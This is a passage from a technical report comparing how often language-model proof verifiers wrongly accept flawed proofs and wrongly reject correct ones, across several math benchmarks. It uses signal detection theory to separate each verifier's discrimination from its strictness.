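| Qwen3.5-27B, without | −0.11 | 0.49 | −3.40 | +1.04 |

Both models agreed much less with the reference grades when the errors were planted. When given a reference solution, they also graded these proofs far more generously, perhaps because a proof with a planted error is otherwise almost a copy of the reference. Such a proof is an extreme case of the polished solution with one early mistake.

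The results differ without a reference, which is how most verifiers work. Qwen3.5-9B was less generous to the proofs with planted errors than to the natural ones, and its typical error was smaller on the planted set (about 2.5 marks against 3.2). Qwen3.5-27B marked the planted proofs more than three points too low. Agreement was lower on the planted errors in all four comparisons, but the graders were not consistently more lenient towards them. The two sets also use different problems, and agreement scores tend to be higher when a set contains a wider spread of grades, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of planting. It also gives no TPR or TNR, because it reports marks instead of verdicts.

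Planted and natural errors do have something in common, since training on planted errors made Qwen3.5-9B better at grading natural ones. Its agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.79 when it had a reference and from 0.47 to 0.53 when it didn't. The larger model's agreement hardly changed, though its typical grading error shrank. Training on planted errors can evidently improve a small model's grading, even if planted errors are a poor guide to how many natural errors it will catch.

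### From final answers to proofs

The main limitation of Zhou and colleagues' work is that their verifiers judged solutions with final answers. A verifier can reject such a solution by getting a different answer, without finding the faulty step. It can't do this with a proof of a given statement, because the conclusion is known in advance and only the argument can be wrong. The explanation for false rejections on hard problems therefore doesn't directly apply to proofs. A verifier might still reject a valid proof because it misjudges a lemma or can't reconstruct a step, but the experiment didn't test this.

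The explanation for missed errors transfers more easily to proofs, because a proof can follow consistently from an early mistake just as a calculation can. The two gaps that Seed-OSS-36B accepted in Hard2Verify were also in fluent work by strong generators. But the direct evidence from proofs comes from only three generators and three verifiers.

Zhou and colleagues also used old models, from 2024 and 2025, and their main tests covered only verifiers that answer without reasoning at length. The two Qwen3 reasoning models also caught fewer errors by stronger generators, though the decline was milder in places. Current verifiers are much stronger, but so are the generators whose proofs they check. A true negative rate of 17% on solutions by Qwen3-32B is therefore not a reliable estimate of how verifiers would perform now.

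## The view that rejecting correct proofs matters as much

A verifier that catches every error is of little use if it also rejects most correct proofs. False rejections hardly seemed to matter on Hard2Verify, because most of the language models accepted more than 90% of correct steps. On AdvancedMathBench, however, they make up almost half of GPT-5.5's mistakes, and on some formal proofs verifiers differ far more in TPR than in TNR.

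### Strictness on graduate-level proofs

Kong and colleagues sorted the wrong verdicts of a strong and a weaker verifier on VerifierBench, where about half of the 888 proofs are correct:

| Wrong verdicts | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct proofs rejected** | **95** | **17** |
| Over-strictness | 94 | 12 |
| Mismatched interpretation | 0 | 5 |
| Other reasons | 1 | 0 |
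| **Flawed proofs accepted** | **112** | **251** |
| Reasoning errors | 74 | 152 |
| Structural errors | 25 | 59 |
| Other errors | 13 | 40 |

GPT-5.5 makes fewer mistakes than Intern-S2 (207 against 268), but 46% of its mistakes are false rejections, compared with 6% of Intern-S2's. Replacing Intern-S2 with GPT-5.5 removes 139 false acceptances and adds 78 false rejections. Even if GPT-5.5 caught every error in the proofs, nearly half of its mistakes would remain.

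Kong and colleagues call a rejection over-strict when it is based on a conventional omission, an equivalent convention or a harmless flaw in presentation. In their example, the verifier rejects a valid argument about stability because the argument omits the routine derivation of a standard linear approximation. A mismatched interpretation is a different kind of mistake. For example, the Borel sets, a standard family of subsets of the real line, can be built from either open or closed intervals, but a verifier that checks for open intervals may reject a valid proof that uses closed ones.

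Reasoning and structural errors account for 88% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted and 84% of those that Intern-S2 accepted. Most of these are the logical leaps and incomplete arguments already counted, but structural errors also include references to the wrong earlier step. In eleven of GPT-5.5's 112 false acceptances, the only error is a wrong reference, so the mathematics can still be sound. For example, step 5 of a proof might credit an equality to step 4 when it comes from steps 2 and 3.

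GPT-5.5 rejects 94 valid proofs over trivial issues and accepts 11 that the experts marked as flawed over an issue that looks just as trivial. Making it stricter or more lenient across the board would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Its judgments seem to differ from the experts' on which small defects matter.

### How much detail a proof needs

That disagreement is hard to avoid. Kong and colleagues told both the verifiers and the human annotators to be conservative about plausible but unsupported claims, and the two still applied different standards. Their prompt for writing ProverBench proofs is even stricter, since it forbids skipping any computation step. A verifier that enforced this rule on VerifierBench would reject proofs that the annotators consider correct.

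Other researchers' grading prompts differ even more. Barkallah and colleagues tell their verifier not to count terseness, skipped arithmetic or skipped routine checks as errors if the intended statement is clear and the rest of the proof still works. Several such gaps together don't count as an error either. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes a small model trained to prove hard theorems, uses a grading prompt with nearly the opposite rule: "Any skipped steps or vague statements should be punished in your score." The prompt makes some allowance for short computations, but not for heavy algebra.

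A simple calculation shows what this does to the two rates. Suppose that 100 proofs include 50 that spell everything out, 30 that are sound but skip routine steps, and 20 with fatal errors. Two verifiers both understand all the mathematics, but the strict one rejects any proof with a skipped step, while the charitable one fills in the step and accepts. Their rates depend on who labelled the proofs:

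| Verifier | Strict labels (TPR / TNR) | Charitable labels (TPR / TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100% / 100% | 62.5% / 100% |
| Charitable | 100% / 40% | 100% / 100% |

Under strict labels, the charitable verifier appears to miss 60% of flawed proofs, although it caught every fatal error. Under charitable labels, the strict verifier appears to reject more than a third of correct proofs. The two verifiers are equally good at mathematics. VerifierBench labels proofs with routine omissions as correct but proofs with slips in notation as flawed, so a consistently strict verifier loses TPR and a consistently charitable one loses TNR. This may explain part of the difference between GPT-5.5 and a lenient model such as Claude Opus 4.8.

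The right amount of detail also depends on the reader. Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert can supply omitted steps and may prefer the most compressed argument, while a novice needs the gaps filled. Among the models they compared, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. A strict verifier would probably reject more of DeepSeek's correct proofs than of Gemini's, so the TPR may depend on the generator's style as well as its accuracy.

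A verifier can reject a proof without identifying an error in it. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* rejects a proof when it has confirmed a flaw, but also when it resumes its reasoning five times in a row without making progress. If the proof is correct, a rejection for lack of progress still counts as a false rejection, even though the agent only failed to finish the check.

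Some disputes over missing detail have a right answer. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* describes a solution that human graders gave one mark out of seven. GPT-5 Mini graded it 16 times without a reference solution and marking scheme, and gave it 2.9 marks on average. It then graded the solution 16 times with them and gave it full marks every time. In a typical response without the reference, it objected that the proof asserted a chain of inequalities "without clear derivation". With the reference, it called the same step "clear and valid". The human grade suggests that the objection was closer to the truth and that the more lenient grading excused a serious gap.

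### Formal proofs, where a program settles the question

With formal proofs, there is much less room for such disputes. The rules determine which steps are valid, and a program can check them. In one of the tasks in ProofGrid, the benchmark by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, each proof is written in a simplified form of natural deduction, a system that derives a conclusion from premises in small explicit steps. Each step states a conclusion and names the earlier lines from which it follows. A tiny proof of this kind looks like this:

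- Premise 1: A
- Premise 2: if A, then B
- Premise 3: if B, then C
- Step 1: B, from premises 1 and 2
- Step 2: C, from step 1 and premise 3

This proof of C is correct. If step 1 concluded "not B" instead, the verifier should reject the proof, name step 1 and give a counterexample. In this counterexample, A, B and C are all true, so every premise holds but "not B" is false.

The real proofs are much longer, with a median of about 72 steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took 300 correct proofs from automatic theorem provers and corrupted 53 of them, for example by negating a conclusion. They also added irrelevant premises to some steps. Step 1 above might also cite premise 3, which is odd but harmless, because whatever follows from two premises still follows from three. A verifier that mistakes the unnecessary citation for an error will reject a correct proof.

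The study tested 24 models released since late 2024. Its published accuracies imply the following rates, with the last column showing how often the model also located the error:

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Flawed proofs with error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 91% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 83% | 47% | 17% |
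| o3-mini | 38% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 12% | 92% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 100% | 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that wrong rejections are the dominant error at every level of ability. But the set of proofs has almost five times as many correct proofs as flawed ones, so a verifier with the same error rate on both kinds would still make 82% of its wrong verdicts on correct proofs. DeepSeek-Reasoner rejected about 41 correct proofs and accepted 28 flawed ones, but these are 17% of the correct proofs and 53% of the flawed ones.

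Eight of the 24 models have a higher error rate on flawed proofs than on correct ones, and all eight are among the 13 most accurate. The conclusion therefore fails for many of the better verifiers, but it holds for the 11 weakest, which all rejected about 60% or more of the correct proofs. Across the 24 models, the standard deviation is about 38 points for the TPR and 15 for the TNR. This is the reverse of the pattern on Hard2Verify, where the TNR varied far more than the TPR.

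Another ProofGrid task shows the same reversal without the lopsided mixture. Its proofs transform an expression by replacing parts of it with equal ones, as in ordinary algebra, and 103 of the 200 proofs are correct. The accepted counts below come from the study, and the rejected ones follow from its overall accuracies to within one or two proofs:

| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted (of 103) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 97) |
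|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 102 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 96 |

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 reject nearly the same number of flawed proofs, so they differ almost entirely in the TPR, the share of correct proofs they accept. The answer format may have contributed, because a model had to document every replacement in every step to accept a proof but only had to describe a single error to reject one.

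### What the false rejections look like

Models retract some of their objections to correct formal proofs while writing them. GPT-4.1 rejected a correct proof over one line, then argued at length that the line was fine, looked for other errors, found none and declared the proof correct, all in the field for describing the error. Grok-4 did the same in a page-long entry. False objections also tend to be long. DeepSeek-V3's averaged 424 characters, compared with 281 for its correct error descriptions.

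Models also apply the same rule inconsistently from one proof to another. For example, "A or not B" and B together imply A, because B contradicts "not B". GPT-5 rejected a step of this kind on the ground that B is not the opposite of "not B", although the instructions defined opposites as working in both directions. GPT-5.2 made similar objections in some proofs and accepted equivalent steps in others. The program had already determined which steps were valid, so these objections are mistakes and not a stricter standard of rigour.

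The accuracy of strong models on this task hardly fell as proofs got longer, even though longer proofs give a verifier more chances to raise a false objection. Strong models did worse on a harder set of 50 proofs, each with at least 720 lines and many nested assumptions. Only nine of these proofs are flawed, so a verifier that accepted everything would be 82% accurate, and none of the four strong models tested reached that level. GPT-5.4 gave 26 wrong verdicts. At most nine of those can be false acceptances, so it rejected at least 17 of the 41 correct proofs. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected at least 15, although it had accepted 98% of the correct proofs in the easier task.

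Whether a model errs more by accepting flawed proofs or by rejecting correct ones can also depend on the task. In ProofGrid's basic checking task, where half the proofs were correct, Llama-3.1-405B accepted 84% of all proofs. In the task with 247 correct proofs out of 300, it accepted slightly more than a third. The best models in the basic task also accepted flawed proofs more often than they rejected correct ones. A weak verifier may tend to accept fluent prose and reject long strings of unfamiliar symbols, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

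### Scorers that lean towards rejection

Specialised scorers can be too harsh on whole proofs, as the process reward models in Hard2Verify were. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, gives a more lopsided example. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical solutions, rejected 39.2% of correct responses but accepted only 2.0% of corrupted ones (TPR 60.8%, TNR 98.0%), so nearly all of its weakness lies in false rejections. However, the errors were planted, so the TNR may not hold for natural ones.

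Most of the checkers in the review judge final answers rather than proofs, but they show how easily the balance between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can change. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rule-based checkers tend to fail when an answer is in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi find that whether a checker errs towards acceptance or rejection depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the type of checker.

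The review also quantifies Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers reject more correct solutions as problems get harder. One verifier rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Its false rejections would therefore look negligible on a test set of easy problems.

### Fatal errors still get through

Kong and colleagues still consider missed errors the main bottleneck, and their counts are good evidence for this. GPT-5.5 accepts about a quarter of flawed proofs even though it is strict enough to reject a fifth of correct ones.

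Different standards can explain only some of these misses. Even if every wrong reference and computational slip were harmless, a generous assumption since a miscalculation can ruin a proof, GPT-5.5 would still have 86 false acceptances and Intern-S2 would have 205, or roughly 20% and 47% of all the flawed proofs. The gap between the two verifiers would still be about 27 points. Some of the remaining errors may also be repairable, because the published counts don't separate fatal errors from recoverable ones. But GPT-5.5's remaining misses include 11 proofs that misread the problem, and one of the benchmark's examples of such a misreading is a proof that covers only large positive values of x when the problem also concerns large negative ones.

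Equal numbers of harsh and lenient verdicts can also hide unequal harm. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) presents ProofGrader, a grader built on o3. Its errors look balanced, since it scored 10.8% of solutions more than one mark too high and 12.2% more than one mark too low. But when a proof rested on a false general claim, ProofGrader often treated the problem as a missing justification and awarded partial credit, even though the false claim invalidated the whole method. This is worse than wrongly rejecting a proof over a routine omission, because adding the missing line usually fixes the omission but can't repair a proof whose central claim is false.

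Gonzalez and colleagues found that language-model judges sometimes identify a fatal error but still give generous partial credit. In one case, several proofs needed a graph to be connected, meaning that a path joins any two of its points, but did not assume it. The human expert gave these proofs half marks, while the models did not penalise the omission properly.

The formal proofs also give less support to the opposing view once the verifier has to find the error. DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3 rejected all 53 flawed proofs in the theorem-prover task, but each located the error in only one of them. Gemini 3 Pro rejected 52 and located the error in 48. Measured this way, error detection varies from 2% to 91%, almost as widely as the TPR. The weakest verifiers on ProofGrid therefore both reject correct proofs and fail to find errors, but the second failure is not visible in their TNR, which is near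 100%.

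## Do weak verifiers lack the ability or apply a lenient standard?

The weakest verifiers on ProofGrid had a high TNR because they rejected nearly every proof, including correct ones. A low TNR is just as ambiguous. A verifier may accept flawed proofs because it can't tell them from correct ones, or because it requires very strong evidence before rejecting any proof. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Psychologists use it to measure, for example, how well people recognize faces, regardless of how readily they say a face is familiar.

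### Two bell curves and a cut-off

Suppose a verifier gathers some amount of evidence that a proof is flawed. These amounts form a bell curve for correct proofs and another of the same width, centred on a higher value, for flawed proofs. The curves overlap because some flawed proofs look sound and some correct ones look suspicious. The verifier rejects a proof if the evidence against it exceeds a cut-off and accepts it otherwise.

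Discrimination, written d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the centres of the two curves. The threshold, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the cut-off. A positive c means the verifier leans towards accepting, and a negative c means it leans towards rejecting.

Both numbers follow from the TPR and TNR. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(97.7%) ≈ 2. If the cut-off lies k standard deviations to the right of the centre for correct proofs, then z(TPR) = k. The same cut-off lies d′ − k to the left of the centre for flawed proofs, so z(TNR) = d′ − k. It follows that

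d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

c = ½ [z(TPR) − z(TNR)]

Here is a verifier with a d′ of 2 at five different thresholds:

| c | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 30.9% |

The TNR falls from 84% to 31% between c = 0 and c = 1.5, although the verifier's ability hasn't changed. A much worse verifier, with a d′ of 1, also has a TNR of 31% if its TPR is 93.3%. Someone comparing it with the verifier in the last row might conclude that the two are about equally good, because their TNRs are equal and both TPRs are high. Near 100%, a few points of TPR correspond to a large change in threshold, so similar TPRs don't show that two verifiers are equally lenient.

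The rows of the table are points on a trade-off (ROC) curve, which plots the share of flawed proofs rejected against the share of correct proofs rejected. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the verifier accepts everything, to the top right, where it rejects everything. It climbs steeply and then flattens, whereas guessing gives a straight diagonal. A stricter verifier is further along the same curve, while one that is better at telling flawed proofs from correct ones has a different curve, which passes closer to the top left corner.

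### Hard2Verify: mostly a difference in ability

Pandit and colleagues published only the rates for their benchmark, so the values of d′ and c below are this report's own calculations from the TPR and TNR for single steps. The last column estimates each verifier's TNR if its threshold were set to accept exactly 95% of correct steps.

| Verifier | d′ | c | TNR | TNR at a TPR of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
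| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 79% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.6 | 67% | 67% |
| o4-mini | 2.0 | 1.0 | 52% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 0.2 | 79% | 63% |
| o3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 62% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.9 | 0.7 | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 48% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 44% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.7 | 1.2 | 38% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.7 | 0.6 | 57% | 51% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 46% | 48% |
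| Seed-OSS-36B | 1.5 | 1.1 | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 48% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 37% | 34% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 28% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 0.9 | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 36% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 14% | 27% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1.0 | 1.5 | 17% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.9 | 1.7 | 10% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8 | 1.4 | 15% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 33% | 18% |
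| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.1 | 1.1 | 13% | 4% |

Weak verifiers are worse at telling flawed steps from correct ones (lower d′), and they also tend to have higher thresholds for flagging a step as flawed (higher c). The correlation between d′ and c is about −0.57. Part of this correlation arises because c measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the distributions for correct and flawed steps, and that midpoint moves when d′ changes. For example, if two verifiers both accept 95% of correct steps, but one has a d′ of 2 and the other a d′ of 1, their c values are 0.6 and 1.1.

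Comparing verifiers at the same TPR avoids this problem. Equalizing the TPR reduces the standard deviation of the TNR across verifiers only from about 20 points to 19. If GPT-5 were lenient enough to accept as many correct steps as Llama-3.3-70B does, it would still reject 59% of flawed steps, compared with Llama's 10%. By this estimate, about 49 points of the 69-point gap between their TNRs come from ability and 20 from leniency.

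Among the better models, the threshold matters more. The TNRs of the seven models after GPT-5 in the table span 35 points, but only 11 when the models are compared at the same TPR. Gemini 2.5 Pro ties with GPT-5 on TNR partly because it is stricter, and o4-mini looks mediocre because it is lenient.

The whole-proof verdicts give a similar ranking, with a d′ of 2.6 for GPT-5, 2.2 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 1.0 for Llama. The thresholds are lower because a verifier rejects the whole proof if it objects to any step. GPT-5's c falls from 0.4 to −0.2, so a verifier that is lenient about steps can be strict about proofs. These estimates are rough because there are only 42 correct proofs. Claude accepted 41 of them, and if it had accepted 40, its d′ would fall from 2.2 to 1.9.

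For process reward models, c depends on the cut-off that the researchers chose, so only d′ describes the model. For single steps, none of the six models has a d′ above 0.8 and the two Skywork models are below zero, so a different cut-off would not have made any of the six a good verifier.

### VerifierBench: mostly a difference in threshold

The same calculation gives a different picture for the accept-or-reject verdicts that Kong and colleagues collected on university-level proofs:

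| Verifier | d′ | c | TNR | TNR at a TPR of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-high | 1.4 | 0.1 | 74% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 1.4 | 0.1 | 73% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.3 | 0.1 | 71% | 37% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 67% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 65% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 63% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.5 | 0.6 | 55% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.5 | 0.8 | 49% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.4 | 1.0 | 39% | 39% |
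| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 39% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 38% | 44% |

The last two open models have identical published rates. This may be a copying error, because their scores differ slightly when the scoring includes the quality of their reasons.

Every verifier except GPT-5.2 has a d′ between 1.2 and 1.5, with a margin of error of about 0.2 on each estimate. Their TNRs range from 38% to 74%, almost entirely because their thresholds differ. GPT-5.5 catches nearly twice as many errors as Claude Opus 4.8 but is no better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones. The similar d′ values also cast doubt on the idea that better proof writers are better at detecting errors, at least on this benchmark. GPT-5.2 is the one clear case of lower ability, but this doesn't show in its TNR of 65%, which is within the range of the others.

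Kong and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about one pair. They attribute Intern-S2's high TPR to a "substantially more permissive verification standard" than GPT-5.5's.

The results on VerifierBench and Hard2Verify differ less than they appear to. VerifierBench includes no models as weak as Llama-3.3-70B or the Qwen2.5 series, and among the better models on Hard2Verify, the threshold also accounts for most of the variation. Ability seems to separate poor verifiers from competent ones, while much of the difference among competent verifiers comes from how strict they are.

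Results on formal proofs also fit this view. The rates on ProofGrid's long proofs imply a d′ of about 2.5 for GPT-5.2, 0.9 for o3-mini and 0.2 for Claude Opus 4. The two weaker models are far too strict, with thresholds of about −0.8 and −1.3. Weak verifiers have a low d′ on both Hard2Verify and ProofGrid, but they are lenient on Hard2Verify and strict on ProofGrid, so leniency is not a general feature of weak verifiers.

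### How the choice of proofs affects the result

The selection of proofs for VerifierBench probably makes the verifiers look closer in ability than they are, because it removed the flawed proofs that Intern-S2 confidently accepted. A stronger verifier would have had the biggest advantage on those proofs.

GPT-5.5 may also be better at recognizing fatal errors than its d′ of 1.4 suggests, because of how the proofs were labeled. Nearly all of its false rejections are over-strict, and many reflect a disagreement about standards, but they lower its d′ just as baseless objections would.

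The main difficulty with Hard2Verify is that several flawed steps often follow from the same mistake, so its 780 flawed steps provide far fewer than 780 independent tests. This makes the estimates of d′ less precise than they would be with 780 independent tests. The estimates also depend on how well a verifier follows the rule about inherited errors.

Values of c from different benchmarks aren't comparable. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, point out that a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels is relative to the benchmark's mix of examples. If one benchmark has subtler errors, the curve for flawed proofs moves left, which also moves the midpoint left, so c rises even if the verifier's cut-off stays the same. gpt-oss-120b has a c of 0.7 on Hard2Verify and 1.0 on VerifierBench, but that doesn't mean it was more lenient on VerifierBench.

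### One point doesn't determine a curve

A larger problem is that each verifier has only one pair of rates. The calculation fills in the rest of the verifier's trade-off curve by assuming two bell curves of equal width, and the data can't confirm that assumption.

The widths may well differ. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions, with the narrower curve about 0.5 to 0.85 times as wide as the other. He measured evidence by the probability a model gave to its own answer, so these ratios may not apply to proofs, but they are reasonable values for testing how much assuming equal widths matters.

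If GPT-5.5-xhigh were as lenient as Claude Opus 4.8, it would reject 35% of flawed proofs, assuming the two curves are equally wide. If one curve is instead 0.6 times as wide as the other, it would reject 51% when the curve for flawed proofs is the wider one and 15% when the curve for correct proofs is. Claude rejects 38%, so the calculation can't show which of the two discriminates better, but in every case most of the original 35-point gap disappears. On Hard2Verify, the same test gives GPT-5 a TNR of 44% to 68% at Llama's TPR, far above Llama's 10%, so the difference in ability between those two holds across these width assumptions.

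A more radical alternative to the bell curves is an all-or-none model, in which Claude recognizes about 36% of the flawed proofs with certainty and cannot tell the rest from correct proofs. It could then become stricter only by rejecting proofs at random. Matching GPT-5.5's TPR of 79% this way, it would reject 49% of flawed proofs, whereas the bell curves predict 75%. If the all-or-none model is right, Claude lacks the ability to find most of the errors it misses, even though its d′ is as high as GPT-5.5's.

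Mixing easy and hard errors produces something close to this. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct proofs and rejects 95% of flawed proofs with easy errors, but only 5% of those with hard errors, which it can't distinguish from correct proofs. If the two kinds of flawed proof are equally common, its TNR is 50% and its d′ is about 1.6. If it becomes strict enough to accept only 80% of correct proofs, the formula predicts a TNR of 79%. The actual TNR is about 60%, because the verifier was already catching nearly all the easy errors and still rejects proofs with hard errors no more often than correct ones.

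### Tracing the whole curve with votes or scores

To decide between these models, a researcher needs several points for each verifier. One way to get them is to ask the verifier for many verdicts on each proof and score the proof by the share of rejections. The researcher can then set the cut-off for rejecting a proof at one rejection, two, and so on, and record both rates at each cut-off. Nie and colleagues did this with 16 verdicts per proof. They emphasize that moving the cut-off selects a point on the verifier's curve but doesn't improve the curve.

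Their results for gpt-oss-120b include the highest TNR it reached while rejecting no more than 5% and no more than 10% of correct proofs. The first of these points yields a prediction of the second under each model:

| Proofs | TNR at 5% | TNR at 10% | Bell curves predict | All-or-none predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 75.6% | 80.6% | 70.8% |
| Putnam problems | 38.4% | 45.5% | 52.7% | 41.6% |
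| Research-level problems | 35.9% | 48.8% | 50.1% | 39.3% |

The measured TNRs at the 10% limit all lie between the two predictions. The verifier rates some of the flawed proofs that pass at the stricter limit as slightly suspicious, but fewer than the bell curves imply. The comparison is rough because the share of correct proofs rejected may be below the limit. Also, the correct proofs in the Putnam set are official solutions, while models wrote the flawed ones, so the verifier could be responding to style.

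The area under the whole curve is more informative. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed proof has a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Nie and colleagues report 0.68 for gpt-oss-120b on the research-level proofs, which is close to the 0.66 expected under the all-or-none model and well below the roughly 0.82 expected under the bell curves. On these proofs, then, changing the verifier's strictness matters only over the first part of the curve. Beyond that, gpt-oss-120b can barely tell the remaining flawed proofs from correct ones, and a stricter standard would mostly make it reject more correct proofs.

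Part of the flattening comes from the voting, since all proofs with no votes against them are tied. More votes would break some of these ties, but Nie and colleagues found that the TNR at a fixed limit on false rejections levels off as the number of votes increases.

A score from inside the model might do better. When a verifier is about to write "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to each, and that probability can rank proofs that would all receive the same verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared verdicts with these probabilities on solutions to GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). A plain verdict gives only one point on the ROC curve, and the area under the straight lines joining that point to the two corners equals balanced accuracy. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the area was 0.582 for verdicts and 0.873 for the probability of "yes". For Llama 3.1, the areas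 were 0.545 and 0.697. The probabilities also did better in the other four comparisons.

Qwen2.5's verdicts were thus little better than chance even though it had good evidence about which solutions were wrong. Under the bell-curve assumption, an area of 0.873 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, and a balanced accuracy of 58% then requires an extreme threshold. This strongly supports the view that some verifiers that seem incapable merely have a badly placed threshold. However, these solutions have final answers that a verifier can check, and proofs usually don't.

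### Experiments that move one and not the other

Researchers can also alter the task and measure whether d′ or c changes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy* to test whether a detailed account of checking makes a reviewer gullible. Five models reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations against several criteria, such as price and service. Half of the recommendations violated one criterion, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the violation. Each recommendation came with no account of how the assistant had reached it, a short account, a detailed one, or a detailed one that also claimed the assistant had double-checked the criterion at issue.

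The reviewers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, but they became more likely to reject good ones. When the customer reviews had no labels saying which restaurant they were about, the share of good recommendations rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed one. Over the same range, the criterion c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while sensitivity, d′, rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which could easily be mistaken for a loss of ability. Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 96%, but two Claude Opus models changed much less.

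The result is clear for the threshold but weaker for discrimination. At a TNR of 100%, z is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly before calculating d′. The reviewers missed about four of 285 bad recommendations without an account and none with the most detailed account, so the apparent rise in d′ comes from a few verdicts and the adjustment. Errors that are hard to find would better test whether a persuasive account can hide them.

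In a closer test, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave three open models 929 correct and 929 flawed math solutions from ProcessBench. In some conditions, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a solution to another problem. This lowered the false rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording.

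c was higher with an earlier exchange than without one in all 15 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. The change in d′ was never significant. Discrimination may still have changed, because d′ is the sum of two z values and c is half their difference, so the sampling error of d′ is twice that of c. Most of the estimated changes in d′ were small increases. When two of the models could reason at length first, c still rose and the change in d′ was very close to zero.

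When the models didn't reason at length first, the greater leniency helped slightly. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, but significantly in only six. Ministral-3-14B, for instance, had been far too strict. With no earlier exchange, it rejected 97% of flawed solutions but also 69% of correct ones, for a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of −1.2. In 41 of 50 false rejections checked by hand, the model's objection was simply wrong. In one, it confirmed that a calculation was correct and then objected to how the calculation handled units.

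Training can also change the threshold more than the ability. When Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2 with a reward only for correct verdicts, its TNR on 94 held-out proofs rose from 51.6% to 67.3%, but its TPR fell from 76.1% to 65.5%. Its d′ rose from about 0.75 to 0.85, well within the margin of error for so few proofs, and c fell from 0.3 to zero. The TNR alone would have suggested a large gain in error detection.

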